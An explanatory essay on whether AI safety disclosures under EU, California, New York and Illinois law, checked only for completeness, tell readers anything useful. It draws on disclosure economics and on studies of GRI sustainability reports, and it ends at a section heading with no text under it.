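# Whether AI safety disclosures checked only for completeness tell readers anything useful

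## What is a form-only check, and which AI disclosures get one?

An AI safety disclosure is a document in which a company that builds AI models reports facts about the models or itself, such as what data it trained them on, how it tested them, and what it does when a test finds something dangerous. Companies first published such documents by choice. The European Union has required one since August 2025 and California several since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All of these laws require companies to publish, but most leave open whether anyone will ever test what the companies wrote.

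The EU's rule on training data is the clearest case. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a public summary of training data from every company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) on the EU market. The company fills in a template, where it ticks one of three size ranges for text, names its web crawlers, and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. The middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission's AI Office "may verify whether the Template has been filled in correctly". The Office will not go through the data work by work, or check whether a company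 used a given book, song or article.

If a newspaper does not find its website on a company's list, the Office's check will not show why. The company may never have scraped the site, the site may have fallen just below the top 10%, or somebody may have left it off. The Commission recommends that companies answer such questions on request, but a company may decline. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, by Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, identifies a similar gap elsewhere in the template. A company must describe how it honoured rights holders' requests to keep their work out of training, but nobody independent checks that it did.

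This is a form-only check, a review of whether each required item is present and in the right format, not whether it is true. The label fits the EU case a little loosely, because "correctly" could be read to include accuracy. The Commission expects companies to report accurately and in good faith. The AI Office can request corrections, and a breach can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that published an obviously false summary could therefore face a correction request or a fine. But the Office gained these enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear how strictly it will apply "correctly".

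### A ladder of checks

Form-only checks are among the least demanding checks on a disclosure. Two stricter kinds come from accounting, where "assurance" means an outside assessor's opinion on a report. In limited assurance, the assessor mostly interviews staff and looks for figures that seem odd, and typically concludes that they found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary financial audit, takes far more testing and ends in a positive opinion that the report is fair.

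A company might publish a document about its new model that says, "The released model refused 97% of 400 test requests for help with biological weapons." The table shows what each check, from weakest to strongest, could do with that statement.

| Check | What the checker does | What the checker could catch | What the checker would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, including the absence of any document |
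| Existence | Opens the web page and sees a document | A missing document | A document without this line |
| Completeness | Ticks off the required items | An empty space where test results belong | A false figure, or "the model performed well" if the rule demands no number |
| Consistency | Compares the line with the company's other documents | A company blog post giving 91% for the same test | A false figure that the company repeats everywhere |
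| Limited assurance | Interviews staff and looks over summary records | A test on an earlier version of the model, if the dates give it away | Failures that staff quietly dropped from the count |
| Reasonable assurance | Traces a sample of the 400 answers to the original logs and scores them again | Dropped failures and generous scoring | Requests so clumsy that any model would refuse them |
| Direct testing | Puts new requests to the released model | A refusal rate that collapses when the request is in another language | Whether the company ever ran its 400 requests |

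Only the existence and completeness checks are form-only. A consistency check goes beyond form by comparing two documents, but the company wrote both, so a careful liar would still pass. Verification means testing a disclosure against evidence its author does not control, and it properly begins when the checker gets access to the logs or the model.

The order in the table is also less strict than it looks. A tester with access to the model can find that it is easy to misuse without learning whether the company described its own testing honestly. An auditor with the logs can confirm that staff ran 400 requests, counted every failure and scored them fairly, without noticing that the requests were useless as a test. Direct testing is most useful to someone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous, but an audit may be more useful to someone who wants to know whether the company keeps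 its word.

### Model cards, system cards and frontier AI frameworks

The documents come in two main types. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses, test results and limits. A longer document that covers safety testing is often called a system card. These names are customary, and lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet their reporting duty in "a system card or model card" without defining either term.

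A frontier AI framework describes how a company that develops the most capable ("frontier") models assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The company explains which abilities would worry it, how it looks for them, and what it will do if it finds them. A model card mostly reports what has already happened, so a statement in it is true or false when the company publishes it. Much of a framework consists of promises, such as "We will not release a model above this threshold without these protections." A promise cannot be false in the same way on the day it is published, and readers can learn whether the company meant it only by watching what the company does later. For this reason, the state laws require large developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

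### California: no reviewer, but a ban on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year count as "large" and have heavier duties. The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

A large developer must publish a framework on its website describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protections, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

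Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include seven items, some of which take seconds to write, such as the company's web address, a way to contact it, the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators could complete the item on evaluators by saying so. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage because a model helps with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision, or escapes control.

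Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years.

Developers post the framework and the transparency reports on their own websites, and nobody is assigned to review and approve them. Under this section, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives only a summary of each large developer's assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one from making such a statement about its compliance with its own framework.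 The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only California's Attorney General can sue a large developer over a violation, for up to $1 million each time.

The check under SB 53 is weaker than a completeness check in one way and stronger in another. In a completeness check, an official compares the disclosure against a list and tells the company if it skipped a topic. A large developer in California that leaves out its test results has broken the law, but no official has the task of noticing, so the gap may stand until a journalist or a rival complains. SB 53 is stronger on accuracy. A completeness checker doesn't check whether the 97% in the invented line is true, but a large developer in California that knows the real figure is 71% can be sued, and the Attorney General can seek the original logs as evidence.

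The good-faith exception narrows the ban considerably. If a faulty scoring script produced the 97% and the staff reasonably trusted it, the developer is probably not liable. The ban also does little about vagueness, since a statement like "we take a rigorous approach to testing" is hard to prove false. And the Attorney General has to learn of a lie before suing over it, which will usually take an insider. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the New York law has no whistleblower provisions.

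### New York: an office, an enforcement unit and a research centre

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final form, closely follows California's law. It has the same ten topics, transparency report, permitted redactions, and ban on false statements with a good-faith exception. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. This difference in wording could matter because it gives an official some ground for calling a vague framework non-compliant. Lawmakers wanted more because they found that the big developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information.

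New York also set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office must review reports of critical safety incidents. It doesn't have to review frameworks, and developers don't have to submit them unless the office writes a rule requiring it. The office can itself impose penalties for false information only in the registration statement, which covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact people. Penalties for a false statement about catastrophic risk require a lawsuit by the Attorney General, who can recover up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

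New York has only begun hiring people to do this work. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and was still recruiting for it.

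The same month, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a more ambitious plan, a research centre at Binghamton University where more than 80 researchers are to test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) described its purpose as checking the companies' work "instead of taking their word". That would put New York at the top of the ladder. But the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to let outsiders examine an unreleased model, a model without its safeguards, or a company's test logs, so the centre may have to work with what any customer can reach or what companies choose to share. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's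 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's public summary and its template are both compulsory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, which covers other duties under the AI Act, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a risk framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summarised versions only if that would help assess or reduce the risk.

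This is close to the reverse of California's approach, since officials receive the documents and the public may see little of them. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly, for instance when the documents don't settle whether a company has complied. This is a reserve power, and a company's documents do not trigger it automatically.

### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside verification of the safety documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies the framework, the transparency report and the false-statement ban almost word for word. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The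 auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The lead auditor must sign a report that covers whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the state of its internal controls and the audit's methods. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The law firm Cooley (2026) calls this a move "from transparency to verification", and the statute is broader than it may first seem. The auditor examines compliance with the whole section, which includes both the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements. An auditor who applied the section in full would have to check whether the 97% figure was true.

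SB 315 does not specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the auditing of frontier AI developers is too new to have many standards or best practices. The statute gives the auditor materials but no express right to run tests on the model. An audit could therefore fall on almost any of the upper rungs, depending on who does it and what the profession comes to expect.

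## What can a reader infer from a statement nobody has verified?

Until the first Illinois audits, in 2028, most people who read an AI safety document will have little more than the developer's word. They can still compare how likely the developer would be to write the same words if they were true and if they were false. Statisticians call the first probability divided by the second the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 supports the claim strongly, and a ratio of 0.1 counts just as strongly against it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls evidence with a ratio of 1 "neutral", since it gives a reader no reason to change their mind.

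### A pass, a fail and a specific claim

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate, and an official then confirms that the developer's safety document contains every required item. How much this should reassure the reader depends on how often developers with adequate safeguards pass this check compared with those without. If 98% of developers with adequate safeguards pass, and 95% of the others do too because a competent writer can complete the document either way, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 61%.

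Now suppose the document also contains a specific claim, such as the invented 97% refusal rate on 400 test requests. Perhaps 80% of adequate developers would publish such a claim, and only 20% of inadequate ones would risk it. All these percentages are made up to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table applies them to 1,000 imaginary developers, 600 of them adequate to match the reader's 60%.

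| What the reader sees | Adequate developers (600) | Inadequate developers (400) | Chance that this developer is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on the form-only check | 588 | 380 | 588 of 968, or 61% |
| A fail on the form-only check | 12 | 20 | 12 of 32, or 38% |
| The specific claim | 480 | 80 | 480 of 560, or 86% |
| No such claim | 120 | 320 | 120 of 440, or 27% |

The sums are quicker in odds, where a 60% chance is 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which for a pass is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. That gives odds of 1.55, or a probability of 1.55 ÷ 2.55 = 61%. For the specific claim, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, so the odds rise to 6 and the probability to 6 ÷ 7 = 86%.

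A pass therefore raises a reader's estimate by about one percentage point. A fail lowers it by 22 points, but only 32 developers in 1,000 fail. It would take about 45 independent passes to provide as much evidence as the single specific claim, and they would not be independent, since a company that fills in one form competently will probably do the same with the next.

The reader's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that 20% of inadequate developers would risk making the claim. If 60% would, the reader's confidence should rise only to 67%, and if 80% would, it should stay at 60%. The sentence about the 400 requests would be identical in all three cases. To judge how much to believe it, a reader has to know what would stop a developer from publishing it falsely, a question economists have studied since the early 1980s.

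### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may write that number on the box, write something looser such as "at least three", or leave the box blank, but may not lie. A rational buyer will assume a blank box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers foresee this, and the buyer always learns the true number.

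The seller with the fullest box gains most by labelling it. That lowers what buyers will pay for the remaining unlabelled boxes, which gives the next seller a reason to label, and so on down to the empty boxes. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to be extremely sceptical about anything left out, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

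This reasoning would let a reader treat a missing AI safety test result as a bad one, but only under demanding assumptions. The seller must know the facts, the buyer must know that the seller knows them, disclosure must cost nothing, and, most importantly, whatever the seller discloses must be true. Grossman deliberately ruled out lying to study what a duty to disclose would add to a law that already forbids it. In the apple example, the seller discloses everything without such a duty because lying is forbidden. A check of form alone enforces a duty to disclose without ensuring that the disclosures are true.

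The bans on false statements in California, New York and Illinois put readers somewhat closer to the position of Grossman's buyer, who can count the apples afterwards at no cost and hold the seller to the label. But readers can't check a safety document that way, because even direct access to the model won't show how the developer ran and counted its own tests.

Some statements can't be checked. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can test because "best" has no fixed meaning. "We take a rigorous approach to testing" has the same problem. Unravelling works on claims that can be checked, such as weights, counts and dates.

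Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. This seems a fair rule for someone reading a system card with a dozen test results, even when every result is accurate. But the rule only works if the reader knows roughly how many other tests there could have been. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which Milgrom describes as an extreme form of verification.

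### When silence means less

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops short if disclosure has a cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his result as a threshold for disclosure that rises with the cost. Verrecchia later showed that the threshold is lower when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more.

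Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, each apple is worth $1, and labelling a box costs $10. A seller with 20 apples gets $20 for a labelled box and keeps $10. If every seller with 20 or fewer apples leaves the box blank, the average blank box holds 10 apples and sells for $10, so the seller with 20 does equally well either way. Sellers with more will label their boxes and sellers with fewer won't. A buyer can therefore infer only that a blank box holds at most 20 apples, not that it is empty. If a label costs $25, the cutoff rises to 50.

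A detailed account of how an AI model failed a cyberattack test could help the developer's competitors or attackers, and California's law allows redactions for both reasons. The allowance is sensible, but it also gives developers an acceptable excuse for leaving out embarrassing results.

The other obstacle is doubt about whether the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who never made one. In the apple example, suppose labels are free again, but one seller in ten has never counted and so cannot label. Buyers will now pay about $24 for a blank box, and every seller who has counted fewer than 24 apples will leave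 the box blank and pass for one who never counted. If half the sellers have never counted, buyers will pay about $41. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, still build on these two obstacles, and in their model too the manager publishes only sufficiently good news.

This suggests that a rule on safety documents should require developers to say whether they ran a given test, as well as what the result was. Otherwise, developers with bad results can pass as developers who never tested. The analogy with apples is imperfect, because a developer who never tested for a dangerous ability isn't as innocent as a seller who never counted the apples. A reader who worries about safety should mark down developers who never tested as well as those with bad results.

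All of these models assume that whatever the manager publishes is true. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, relies on this assumption while acknowledging that many other studies reject it, and defends it by noting that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. An outsider could in principle inspect those budgets. A developer's test logs could serve the same purpose if an outsider had the right to see them, but no outsider inspects them when disclosures are checked only for completeness.

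### Cheap talk

At the opposite extreme, lying carries no penalty and nobody can check a statement afterwards. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an informed sender tells the receiver who acts on the message, in effect, only which range the truth lies in. Messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, and the theorem still holds.

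*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) sets out the standard numerical example, which shows why readers can believe only vague claims. Put the quality of a developer's safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The reader wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the reader's estimate to be 10 points too high. If readers believed precise claims, a developer with a true score of 37 would claim 47, so readers can't believe precise claims. They can believe a developer who says only whether the score is below or above 30. The reader then guesses 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". A developer at exactly 30 would like the reader to guess 40, and both guesses miss that by 25 points. Developers below 30 prefer a guess of 15 and developers above 30 prefer 65, so neither group gains by lying.

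If the developer wants readers' estimate to be only one point too high, its statements can distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wants the estimate to be at least 25 points too high, readers can learn nothing from its statements.

How much a reader can infer therefore depends largely on how far the developer's interests are from the reader's. If a developer wants investors, customers and regulators to think as well as possible of its safeguards, it is past the 25-point limit, and readers can learn nothing from its unverifiable statements. A developer has some reason not to exaggerate if it expects hospitals or banks to rely on its statements and expects to answer for the consequences. Most developers probably write the same document for both kinds of reader.

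### What a lie costs

Real disclosures fall between Grossman's honest labels and cheap talk. In Kartik's model, the sender faces a penalty for lying that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty could come from the chance that an auditor catches the lie, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender therefore overstates, and readers who know this discount the claims.

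In an example worked from Kartik's formulas, a developer wants the reader's estimate to be 50 points too high. Under cheap talk it could convey nothing, but here it also faces a penalty for exaggeration, weighted equally with its interest in the reader's estimate. A developer with a true score of 10 then claims about 35, one with a score of 39 claims about 79, and all those with higher scores claim 100. A reader who understands this takes a claim of 35 to mean 10, and a claim of 100 to mean anything from 39 upwards, with an average of about 70.

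If a developer with a true score of 35 honestly reports 35, the reader will take it for a 10. The reader learns most about the worst developers and least about the best, who all make the same claim. A larger penalty shrinks this top group and brings the other claims closer to the truth, but no penalty is large enough to eliminate the group. If the penalty falls to a quarter of its weight in this example, every developer claims 100 and the reader learns nothing from the document. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm has an underwriting relationship with the company.

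Checking a disclosure only for completeness discourages omissions but not lies. Legal bans on false statements do discourage lying, but perhaps not by much. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. Investor lawsuits or angry customers might cost the company more.

Developers can avoid most of this cost by being vague. When Kartik extends the model to vague statements, one natural approach is to judge each statement by its most favourable interpretation, so a developer with a true score of 31 faces no penalty for saying "between 30 and 100". In the equilibrium he describes, readers protect themselves by treating any range as its lowest point. Readers of safety documents would benefit from doing the same. "Our safeguards substantially reduce the risk" is compatible with a very modest reduction, and a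 developer with a better number could have published it.

### Guarantees and repeated dealing

Sellers have two other ways to make an uncheckable statement believable. One is to offer a warranty, as in Grossman's model. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built, but can see whether it breaks down. If the seller promises to pay for breakdowns, the buyer doesn't need to trust the seller's claims about quality. Buyers in the model take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of a bad product, so every seller offers a full one.

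Grossman's argument about guarantees fits catastrophic risk badly. He assumes that customers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but some users of AI models try hard to break the safeguards. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless developer could promise compensation and expect never to pay it, and the damage might exceed what the company owns. A guarantee against smaller, more frequent failures would be closer to Grossman's case. For instance, a developer could offer a cash reward to anyone who gets a forbidden answer out of the model.

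Repeated dealings can also make an unverified statement credible. Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, models a manager who tells an investor something the investor can't verify. If they meet only once, no communication occurs. If they meet repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, provided that the manager is patient enough to care about future meetings, a later accounting report is good enough to show whether the earlier statement was true, and the investor judges the manager over a long enough period.

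AI developers may well meet the condition about patience, since the largest hope to be selling models for decades, but the condition about a later report is harder to meet. A company that forecasts its earnings has to publish audited earnings some months later, but no comparable report follows a claim that a model can't help to build a weapon. If no disaster happens, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model. An outside tester's results or a reported incident can sometimes provide the later check, and evidence from company reporting is a better guide than theory to how much such checks help. The record is also short so far, since California's law is less than a year old.

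*The forward-looking disclosures of corporate managers* models statements about the future, which differ a little from reports. In the model, a long-lived manager raises money from a succession of short-lived investors. If disclosure is costly, the manager never makes an uninformative statement about a project's prospects. Managers of opaque and profitable firms adopt a policy of accuracy, while managers of transparent firms with high disclosure costs say nothing about the future. A frontier AI framework is full of statements about the future, but the law requires large developers to publish one, so readers can't infer from its existence alone that the company had something to convey.

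### Missing items, contents and changes

A reader of an unverified document can look for missing items, read what the developer wrote under each heading, and compare the document with the previous version. Each of these requires separate reasoning.

A reader with the list of requirements can spot a missing item without an official's help. If the law requires the item and the developer has given no reason for leaving it out, the main explanations are carelessness and concealment, and neither is reassuring. The gap is weaker evidence if the item is optional, or if the developer has cited trade secrets or may never have run the test. Officials can also remove this warning sign without making anyone safer. If they remind the developer about the gap, it can fill the space with a sentence so general that almost any organisation could publish it truthfully, and the reader learns nothing from it.

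A reader can infer more from an unverified statement when the developer would lose more by getting it wrong. Rivals, employees and journalists can contradict a specific claim, such as a precise number, a named outside tester or a date. They can't contradict boilerplate, so good and bad developers publish it about equally often, and it barely helps a reader tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

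A change in a statement can be informative even when neither version is informative alone. Suppose a developer's framework once promised that it "will not release" a model above some threshold without certain protections, and now promises only to "consider" the protections before release. A developer whose protections are on schedule has little reason to make that edit. If 5% of adequate developers and 30% of inadequate ones would make it (these figures are also invented), the likelihood ratio is one sixth, and a reader who was 60% confident that the developer was adequate should drop to 20%. The reader doesn't have to believe either version, only that someone at the company had a reason for the change. Research on company filings has found that edits like this are informative.

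Some edits to a disclosure are innocent, such as when a new lawyer tidies the prose or a regulator issues a new template. Readers also need a copy of the old version to compare. Once developers notice that outsiders compare versions, the cautious ones will write vaguely from the start, because a promise to "consider appropriate protections" never has to change.

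## What happened when sustainability reports were checked only for completeness?

Companies were publishing sustainability reports long before anyone published a model card. The reports cover topics such as pollution, workplace injuries and the treatment of suppliers' staff, and many were checked only for completeness. Researchers have been able to compare some of them with evidence from outside the company, such as mine leaks, regulators' fines and newspaper coverage of both. Most of this research is about a grading scheme run by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam. A 2014 EU law provides a second case, with an even weaker check.

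### What an A+ meant

GRI writes the guidelines that most large companies use for these reports. The guidelines consist of numbered indicators, each listing facts or figures to supply. For the indicator on workplace injuries, for instance, companies must report the number of deaths and the rates of injury, occupational disease, lost days and absence. They must break all of these down by region and give separate figures for contractors.

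Between 2006 and 2013, a company could give its own report an "Application Level" of C, B or A, depending on how many indicators the report covered. For an A, it had to cover every core indicator and those for its industry, or explain each omission. It could add a "+" if an outside firm had given assurance on the report. The company also published a content index, a table marking each indicator as fully, partially or not reported and giving its page number.

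A company could stop there, or it could ask GRI or its assurer to check its Application Level. If GRI did the check, its staff looked at whether the report addressed the required number and range of indicators and, for a sample of them, whether the index was right. A company that passed could print an icon with GRI's name and the letter on its report. GRI said the icon was not an opinion on the company's performance or the quality of its information. The "+" was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since the company chose the assurer and decided which parts of the report to submit.

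A mining company with a bad accident record could therefore earn an A by reporting its accidents in full, along with everything else on the list. BSR, a business network that advises companies on sustainability, explained that GRI meant the letters to show how transparent a company was, not how good its report was. According to Reuters Events, some companies liked the letters because they looked like a quality mark, which some people might take as a sign of good performance.

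### Did the reports contain what the companies claimed?

A completeness check should at least catch a company that claims to have reported something and hasn't. Catalyst Australia, a policy network that worked closely with trade unions, checked 16 large Australian companies for this in its *GRI Reporting Snapshot* (2014). It compared each company's claims on up to 21 indicators with the contents of its report. Fourteen had claimed to report more than they did. In the worst case, the report supported only 54% of the company's claims.

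Often a company claimed to report an indicator fully but supplied only part of the information, such as total staff numbers without the breakdown by region, and sometimes it supplied none. Inaccurate claims were more common on subjects that companies find awkward. At most 29% of the claims on any economic or environmental indicator were inaccurate, compared with about 40% on labour standards and more than half on nearly every human rights indicator.

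Catalyst also listed which companies had asked for a check of their index and which had bought assurance, so its figures allow a rough comparison. The table gives simple averages.

| Group | Companies | Average share of claims that the report supported |
|---|---|---|
| Index checked by GRI, alone or with the assurer | 5 | 75% |
| Index checked by the assurer only | 6 | 83% |
| Index not checked | 5 | 76% |
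| Report with outside assurance | 13 | 79% |
| Report without outside assurance | 3 | 77% |

The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from checking. The five unchecked companies range from 54% to 100%. Companies also decided whether to ask for a check, and those that expected trouble may have been more likely to ask. But the top row is evidence against the check even without a comparison. GRI's staff had looked at these five indexes to confirm that they were right, yet about a quarter of the claims that Catalyst tested were wrong. Sampling probably accounts for some of this, and Catalyst may have read the guidelines more strictly than GRI did.

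The letter grades were no better as a guide. The seven companies that claimed an A averaged 74%, the eight that claimed a B averaged 80%, and the only company with a C scored 100%. These differences may have little to do with honesty, because a company that wants an A has to claim the human rights indicators, which nearly every company gets wrong, while one content with a C can skip most of them.

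*Have labour practices and human rights disclosures enhanced corporate accountability?* describes a similar test on a much larger scale. In 2011 Parsa, Roper and colleagues collected the latest sustainability reports of the 250 largest companies on the Forbes list. They kept the 131 reports that included a GRI index and checked nine labour indicators and six on human rights. Depending on the indicator, 26% to 73% of companies claimed to have reported more than they had on labour, and 17% to 60% did so on human rights.

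The best-known figures from this research are more dramatic. The commentator Mallen Baker summarised an early account in which 86% of companies claimed to report on the top workforce indicators and only 11% did so in full. For human rights, the figures were 62% and 20%. The workforce figures are a little misleading, because the 11% matches the published result for a single indicator, the breakdown of the workforce by type of employment, and a further 59% of companies reported part of what that indicator asks for. Parsa and colleagues put the share that over-claimed on it at 64%.

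The test was also strict. A company that supplied nine of the ten injury figures counted as reporting partially, and one that listed an indicator without marking it "full" or "partial" counted as claiming full disclosure. Both rules increase the number of over-claims.

However, strictness can't explain the result for the indicator on human rights in investment agreements. GRI asks how many significant agreements contain human rights clauses and how many the company has screened. About 92% of companies supplied neither figure, yet 54% over-claimed. So about half of these very large companies must have claimed to report on the indicator while supplying nothing it asks for.

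The companies usually supplied boilerplate. Bayer wrote that it "pays special attention to respect for human rights" and mentioned its code of conduct for suppliers. PetroChina claimed full disclosure on the breakdown of its workforce but wrote that it followed Chinese labour law. China Mobile claimed full disclosure on help for staff and families with serious diseases, but wrote about its health and safety systems and scored zero on every item. Such statements may well be true, and they would satisfy a checker who only looks for some text on the right subject, since the index lists a page for each and that page has a relevant paragraph.

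Anyone with the guidelines could have found these gaps, since the reports were public. Baker thought the real scandal was that nobody had, and concluded that about half of the information in a standard sustainability report interests no one. Another explanation is that checking takes a lot of work. The closest reading of such reports, by the management scholar Olivier Boiral, took nearly two years and covered 23 of them. Either explanation is a bad sign for a law like SB 53, which relies on outsiders to notice gaps.

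### What the A-grade reports left out

Parsa and colleagues and Catalyst used their own indexes to check companies' reports. By the ladder in the first section, that is a completeness check done properly, and neither team checked whether a reported injury rate was correct. Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, went further by looking for events that the companies should have reported.

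He took every report for 2007 by an energy or mining company that GRI listed at level A or A+. The 23 reports totaled about 2,700 pages, and 19 were listed at A+. Five researchers then searched newspapers, court and government documents and campaign groups' websites for serious events of that year, such as spills, lawsuits and conflicts with local residents. They kept an event only if two independent sources reported it and it fell under one of GRI's indicators, which left 116 events.

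The companies reported 10% of these events clearly, left out 54%, and covered the other 36% so vaguely or selectively that a reader could hardly have recognised the problem. Boiral's abstract combines the last two groups and gives the share "not reported" as 90%. Energy companies reported only about 6% clearly.

BP clearly reported that it had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska and faced up to three years' probation. The European Commission was investigating RWE, a German energy company, for shutting competitors out of the gas market. RWE described its commitment to open networks and mentioned only that the Commission was "demanding" that independent companies run them. Newmont, a mining company, left out accusations that its Yanacocha mine in Peru had polluted drinking water and violated indigenous rights, but devoted a section to the mine's reputation as a leader on human rights.

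Teck Cominco ran the Red Dog mine in Alaska, which US regulators had ranked as the country's top toxic polluter for six years in a row. In 2007, residents announced that they would sue over more than 770 alleged violations of environmental rules. The company did not mention this explicitly, but wrote that 99.9% of the releases consisted of rock that it had stored responsibly on site. That may be accurate, and an assurer could have confirmed it from the company's records without readers learning about the lawsuit.

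The pictures were even more one-sided. Boiral's team classified 1,258 photographs, mostly of landscapes, animals, smiling children and employees working on worthy projects. Only ten clearly showed pollution. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, reported 86 spills in its text but illustrated the subject with a photograph of a training exercise.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reader could learn from a clean report. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a mining company had a serious incident last year, and then finds no clear account of one in its A+ report. A company with no incident will always produce such a report, and on Boiral's figures a company with an incident will do so 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the reader's estimate should fall from 50% to about 47%. If the reader also treats vague passages as warnings and finds no trace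 of an incident, the ratio is 0.54 and the estimate falls to 35%. That fall is probably too large, because it assumes that companies without incidents never write vague passages.

Boiral could only find events that made the news. Companies may be more willing to mention scandals that everyone has heard of, in which case the true rate of disclosure would be even lower than he estimated. On the other hand, some of the events were accusations that the companies disputed. In at least two of the cases against Shell, the official decisions that Boiral cites date from 2008, when the company may already have finished its 2007 report. GRI's principles would still have required a mention of the disputes, since a report is supposed to respond to the reasonable concerns of outsiders. Boiral argued that GRI should explicitly require companies to list the year's main events and answer the main criticisms,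 which would have taken a few pages.

He chose reports by their letter grade, and a check by GRI's staff was optional, so his findings are direct evidence about the A grade and the "+" but only indirect evidence about the check. He also had no C-grade or ungraded reports for comparison. If companies without a grade reported only 2% of their bad news, an A would be informative after all, but they might have reported 20%.

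### Could readers at least compare companies?

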